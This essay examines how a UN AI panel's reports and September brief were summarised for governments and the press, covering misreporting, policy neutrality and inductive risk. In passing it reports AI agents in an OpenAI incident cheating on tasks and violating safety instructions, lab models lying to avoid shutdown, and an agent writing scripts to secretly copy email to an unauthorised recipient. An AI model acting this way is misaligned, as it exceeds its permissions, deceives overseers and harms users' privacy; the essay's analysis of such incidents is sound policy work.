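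In the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel gives two interpretations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions. The evidence for the first is strong, since several layers of protection failed at once. One documented case can also support the second if the claim is only that this can happen.

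According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the tasks OpenAI had set were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and the company had told the model to act like a hacker. So agents with achievable tasks and ordinary instructions might cheat far less often.

The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It adds that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones, which leans towards precaution. It also reports that some experts find human extinction plausible while others consider it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This improves on the July report, whose executive summary mentioned no disagreement among experts. The members describe how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, but they do not recommend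 a policy.

### How people received the brief

Some journalists reported that it made recommendations anyway. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* said the panel had called for governments and companies to adapt their safeguards, and Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* said much the same. This probably came from the press release, which quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards".

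Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* also stated a finding more strongly than the press release did. The release suggests only that AI safety "may be becoming" a question of collective security and not just of how companies are run, but the article says it "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The journalist probably worked from the release, because the article prints Lu's long sentence twice, exactly as the release does.

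The panel is partly to blame, because its release contains the dramatic line that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Yet at an event that day, according to The Straits Times, Bengio said the trouble with shouting very loudly is that other people can shout too.

Secretary-General Guterres strongly supported the brief and, according to dpa-AFX, encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. In effect, he was inviting the outside review that a full Safety Report gets before publication. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, but they adopted the declaration within hours of the brief, so it is poor evidence of the brief's influence.

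The most detailed criticism came two weeks later from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), two of whom had also criticised the July report. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* first questions the choice of case. Ressa had said in July that members had discussed a brief on children, so the panel did have other subjects in mind. Two published investigations of the break-in gave the panel unusually good material, but a panel that always picks the best-documented dramatic incident will neglect harms that build up slowly.

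Tucker and colleagues object mainly that the panel treats a company's failure as a technical problem of the model. In their view, the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel had told Straight Arrow in July that talk of AI "going rogue" lets companies avoid blame. Tucker and colleagues think that existing liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, without appealing to contested catastrophic risks.

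The panel discussed civil liability and its difficulties, such as proving what caused the damage and covering losses too large for one firm. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that has learned a bad goal, but they suggest different remedies. If better isolation would have prevented the break-in, a government can demand it now, whereas nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably avoid such goals. The balance between the explanations therefore matters to a reader in government, even when both are correct.

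Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, yet it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. The criticism is fair, because the evidence cannot establish that motive. But the critics go too far in treating the agents' messages only as plausible text. The agents used them to divide up work and share discoveries, so the messages help explain what the agents did, whatever they reveal about minds.

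In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Such ties would make it more important for the panel to explain why it gave so much space to the model and how it weighed OpenAI's own account, though they would not show that anyone softened the brief.

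Governments could also hear directly from the investigators. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed. The panel's brief was at best a second source for American senators, but it was probably more useful to governments that have no similar organisation to call as a witness.

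### What goes out of date in a brief

The ageing formula doesn't apply to the panel's account of July 2026, because later models cannot change what the agents did then. The panel's statements about the present are less durable. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour at about the time the brief appeared. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

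These cases support Bengio's remark that the break-in was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. They don't show that such behaviour is becoming more common, because OpenAI had just introduced a new system for disclosing it. An updated brief could add a paragraph on them that includes this warning.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to post updated versions of its brief at the same link and to list the earlier ones. This helps readers who want the latest text, but a speech or law that cites only the link may later point to different wording. Anyone who quotes the brief should therefore give the version number and date.

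## Presenting findings to governments

Few ministers read an assessment in full. Most read only the executive summary, a press release, a newspaper article or a note from an adviser who has read one of these. Each time someone shortens the text, a finding can lose its conditions or turn into advice.

### Relevant but not prescriptive

The UN Panel's findings are supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A finding is relevant if knowing it could change what a government decides. It becomes prescriptive when the panel tells the government what to decide. The panel can also make conditional statements, such as "if a government wants fewer deepfake scams, this measure will probably help". The evidence has to support the link between the measure and the goal, and the government has to remain free to put other goals first.

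At the launch of the July report, several journalists pressed the co-chairs on its lack of recommendations. According to the United Nations' automated transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. He said that facts and preferences are different and that the truth suffers when people mix them, as had happened to some extent with the IPCC's summaries. Ressa added that omitting recommendations makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent years explaining the science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that scientists can argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa do, and that the UN had created the Global Dialogue for the political questions.

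This division of labour is sensible, but in its July report the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't always keep to it.

| Passage | What evidence can establish | What the panel adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer chatbots | Some chatbots harm some users | Law is the right remedy |
| Agentic AI "demands action" | Existing oversight assumes a person in the loop | Governments must respond |
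| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems work | Design choices affect how persuasive a system is | One reform should come before the others |
| "A balanced approach" would combine binding law with voluntary measures | Both kinds of instrument exist | A mixture is better than either alone |
| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for talks between developers and states | Existing forums are partial and irregular | The UN would be a good host |

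The panel's remarks on governance instruments are the hardest to defend, because its own evidence doesn't support them. It counts more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and reports that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It lists whether they work as an evidence gap and calls the evidence "thin", yet it also writes that "most instruments needed already exist". Nobody can know which instruments governments need without knowing which ones work. Reporting only the number of instruments and the lack of evidence for them would have been useful to a ministry, as a warning not to copy a rule merely because other countries have it.

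Readers should also be more careful with sentences that favour the institution behind a panel. Besides the UN-based platform, the panel suggests that the Global Fund on AI "may help". The fund was proposed by Secretary-General Guterres, who had selected the 40 candidates for the panel. The sentence is mild and nothing suggests that he asked for it, but the panel offers no evidence on how such a fund would perform.

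A text can also influence governments without using the word "should". Tucker and colleagues call the panel's September brief a "dangerous precedent at the science–policy interface" because it focuses on the model rather than the company. A reader can look for such a slant by comparing how much space each possible remedy gets, since checking for words like "needed" would not reveal it.

### One finding on its way to the headlines

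The July report's finding on control over AI shows how wording changes between a panel's chapters and the news.

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter on governance | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped" | |
| Executive summary | Such methods "are lacking", and there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions | The claim about methods is stronger |
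| Bengio in the press release | Science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" | A broken instruction has become a catastrophe |
| Ressa at the briefing | "Control is not guaranteed" | The wording is shorter, but she goes on to mention the laboratory |
| Guterres at the briefing | "Do not wait" | The message is now an instruction |
| News reports | A UN panel warns that nothing guarantees against catastrophic harm | Bengio's sentence has become the panel's |

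A method described as underdeveloped may work some of the time, while one described as lacking doesn't exist. The summary is more precise than the body on another point. It specifies that systems broke safety instructions in laboratories, while the body mentions models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" without saying where this happened.

The biggest change came in the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where Bengio spoke about catastrophe with the certainty that the panel's summary had used for agents violating instructions. An agent that deletes the wrong file violates an instruction, but that is far from a catastrophe. The summary does say elsewhere that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is a less certain claim. "Cannot guarantee" is also weaker than it sounds, because it is true whether the chance of catastrophe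 is 50% or one in a million. Engineers can't guarantee that an airliner will never crash either, but they have tested methods for showing that a crash is very unlikely. Ministers need to know that nobody has comparable methods for highly autonomous AI.

When Guterres told governments "do not wait", he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He called it "my message to governments" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026) and left before the questions out of respect for the panel's independence. He had been less careful in February, when he said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality" (AFP, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026). Building such controls is a task for engineers and is outside the panel's mandate.

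Allwork.Space's *UN Panel Warns Unchecked AI Progress Could Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2026) attributes Bengio's statement about catastrophic harm to the whole panel. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, opens by saying that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, without mentioning in that sentence that this happened in a laboratory. dpa-AFX's headline, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, presents Ressa's opinion, taken from the press release, as the result of a study.

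Ressa also told journalists that the report was "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But the disclaimer at the front refers only to a broad consensus, so some sentences may go further than some members would.

#### Changes made inside the UN

Several qualifications disappeared before any outside journalist reported on the text. The panel had written that agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". UN News' *‘The science is here’* dropped the condition and listed the prediction among the panel's warnings. dpa-AFX then repeated this version almost word for word. UN News also reported that the risks were "already" too high, a word that Ressa's statement doesn't contain.

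*AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), another UN News article, is subtitled "Why the world needs to act now". Dickinson writes that the panel warned that the window for effective global governance might not stay open for long. In its introduction, the panel states only that the window "remains open", though it allows, in its account of the evidence dilemma, that evidence may arrive too late. The mistaken claim that the September brief called for stronger safeguards also appeared in the headline of a UN News story that the website Global Issues republished.

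Some changes altered the meaning of a finding without making it more alarming. In its governance chapter, the panel writes that governance instruments are concentrated "at the corporate level", meaning that companies rather than states run most of them. The executive summary changed this to "among a few corporations", which is a different claim, and UN News repeated the error.

Outside media introduced their own errors. The Next Web (2026), like Business Standard, misreported the length of certain software tasks as the "complexity of tasks". Other outlets were careful. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) took its headline from the most dramatic line of the September release, but kept the cautious wording that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times had turned that wording into a demand.

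A panel can prevent many of these errors by having the people who drafted a chapter check the summary and press release against it. It can also write the short version itself and include the conditions, so that journalists can copy it without misstating the findings. For example, it could write, "Methods for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control are underdeveloped. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. We have not estimated how likely this is to cause serious harm."

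### How much evidence policy should require

Even when a finding reaches a government intact, the government must decide whether it justifies a new law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring too much evidence before regulating favours inaction. It points out that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, researchers prefer effects that are easy to measure, and harms without precedent have left no data. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore keep neglecting the same kinds of risk. The paper adds that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

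The argument about skewed evidence is stronger than the comparison with tobacco. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so tobacco companies that later asked for more research were disputing evidence that already existed. For the most severe AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. A request for evidence can also be reasonable even if it suits the company making it.

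Casper and his co-authors want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They don't conclude that governments should regulate on suspicion.

Bommasani and colleagues propose similar measures in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), although they are more supportive of evidence-based policy. They think that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage developers to test models before release, require them to publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Narayanan co-wrote the paper although he considers catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, which suggests that people who disagree about the size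 of the danger can agree on rules that would help to measure it.

They disagree about imposing restrictions with significant drawbacks in the meantime, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. The UN Panel's July report gives examples of such drawbacks. A ban on generative AI for minors would also block useful applications in education and health. Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, would affect developers in poorer countries who use these models to predict crop yields and analyse medical images.

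Open-weight models also show why waiting to restrict them can be risky. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a government can lift a restriction later. This is a reason for caution before release, but not a conclusive one, because a patient who misses a diagnosis during the delay can't get the lost time back.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the problem behind this dispute inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should require much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison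 than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

The break-even probability for a measure can be written as a formula. Suppose a measure would cost society c if the risk turned out not to be real, and would save society b, after its costs, if the risk was real. The measure is worth taking if the probability p of the risk satisfies

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a harm would cost society 100 units. An incident-reporting rule that prevents it at a cost of 1 unit is worth adopting if the probability of the harm is above 1%. A licensing system that prevents it at a cost of 33 units is worth adopting only if the probability is above 33%. At a probability of 10%, a government could reasonably adopt the first and reject the second. This is one reason why rules that generate evidence, such as incident reporting, attract support from people who oppose stricter ones. The calculation leaves out that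 the evidence may improve next year, which makes inexpensive, reversible measures even more attractive.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever makes the decision weigh the stakes. The rule of policy neutrality is supposed to work in roughly this way. Rudner had anticipated the reply and thought the same problem would arise for the probability, since a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has already accepted that the evidence is good enough to support that number.

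Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers choose which errors to risk long before anyone writes a conclusion. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers from an experiment on dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone who worries more about missing a poison than about needless regulation will count the borderline slides as cancer. AI researchers make the same kind of choice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to decide how clear a report must be to count as an incident, and a slightly stricter threshold would have removed most of their cases.

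In her later work, Douglas accepts that values may influence how much evidence a scientist requires, but not that they may replace evidence. A panel may require less evidence to mention a possible pandemic than to mention a possible spelling error in a chatbot's answers, but the severity of a pandemic is not a reason to raise the estimate of its probability.

Both co-chairs made such judgements at the launch. Ressa explained that "the most contested findings demand the most evidence", which means that the panel took more care to avoid false alarms than missed dangers when findings were disputed. Bengio said that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had earned their reputation by waiting for solid data, but that this "might not be appropriate now" because AI is developing so fast. He recommended a lower threshold of evidence for economists than the one Ressa described for the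 panel. Both positions are defensible, but neither follows from the evidence alone, so the panel should state in its reports which threshold it used. It could also list severe but poorly supported possibilities separately, so that governments can apply their own thresholds.

#### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle applies when evidence is incomplete and the possible harm is serious. Under a weaker version, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a stronger version, set out in the Wingspread declaration of 1998, the proponent of an activity, and not the public, "should bear the burden of proof" (quoted in Kyler, 2026, *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*). Applied to AI, this would require developers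 to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including precautionary measures. For example, a rule that delays a medical AI system might cause deaths, and its proponents can't prove that it won't. The version in the Rio Declaration avoids most of this problem because it covers only cost-effective measures.

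The UN Panel's September brief makes a weaker claim than either declaration, though it may sound like an appeal to the principle. According to the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This reasoning is sound, but the panel only refuses to infer safety from ignorance. It doesn't say which measures are worth their cost or who has to prove what. Neither the press release nor the panel's web page for the brief names the principle. A reader who wants to invoke it has to add a judgement about the stakes, which is for governments to make.

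### Which governments can use the reports

Governments differ greatly in how well they can check a report. A country with its own AI safety institute can repeat a test or question the developer, but countries without one have to take the summary on trust, so they suffer most when it is wrong.

The UN Panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development body of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, most of them in the global South. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in the technology and adapt their rules. A ministry where nobody evaluates models has little use for a finding about evaluation awareness, and might get more from a short note on what to ask a supplier before buying a system.

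### Cited or acted on

In 1979 the sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished several ways governments use research. Sometimes a finding changes a particular decision. More often, research gradually changes how officials think about a problem. Officials also cite research to support decisions they have already made, so a citation alone doesn't show how the research was used.

There is good evidence that governments pay attention to the AI reports. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a February session at which Bengio discussed the Safety Report with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. The UN Panel presented its work to the General Assembly in June, and its findings were presented to governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. But the Panel's report had come out only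 five days before the Geneva meeting. Most delegations had probably settled their positions by then, so it had little chance to change them.

The declaration that 22 countries adopted in New York on 21 September has more content. dpa-AFX reports that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the initiative, and that the signatories want AI to remain "under human direction, insight and control". The signatories also call for exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The brief came too late to shape the declaration, but the July report might have influenced it, since the panel had described the lack of independent verification. Checking this would require drafts from before and after 1 July, or an official's account of what changed and why.

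California offers a clearer case. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on AI safety and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published its report in June 2025. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener added transparency requirements to a narrower bill he had already introduced, and said he had based them on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September. The experts very probably influenced the law, because the text changed after their report, in the direction it had recommended, and Wiener gave the report as his reason. They can't be credited with the law's whistleblower protections, which were in the bill before they finished the report.

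The Californian experts' influence is easier to trace because they were allowed to make recommendations. Influence is harder to trace when a panel only describes evidence, so a lack of visible influence is weak evidence that the panel had none.

Ideas can also reach policymakers through people. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Where the code resembles the Safety Report, officials may have learned from the report, or Bengio may have brought the same ideas to both.
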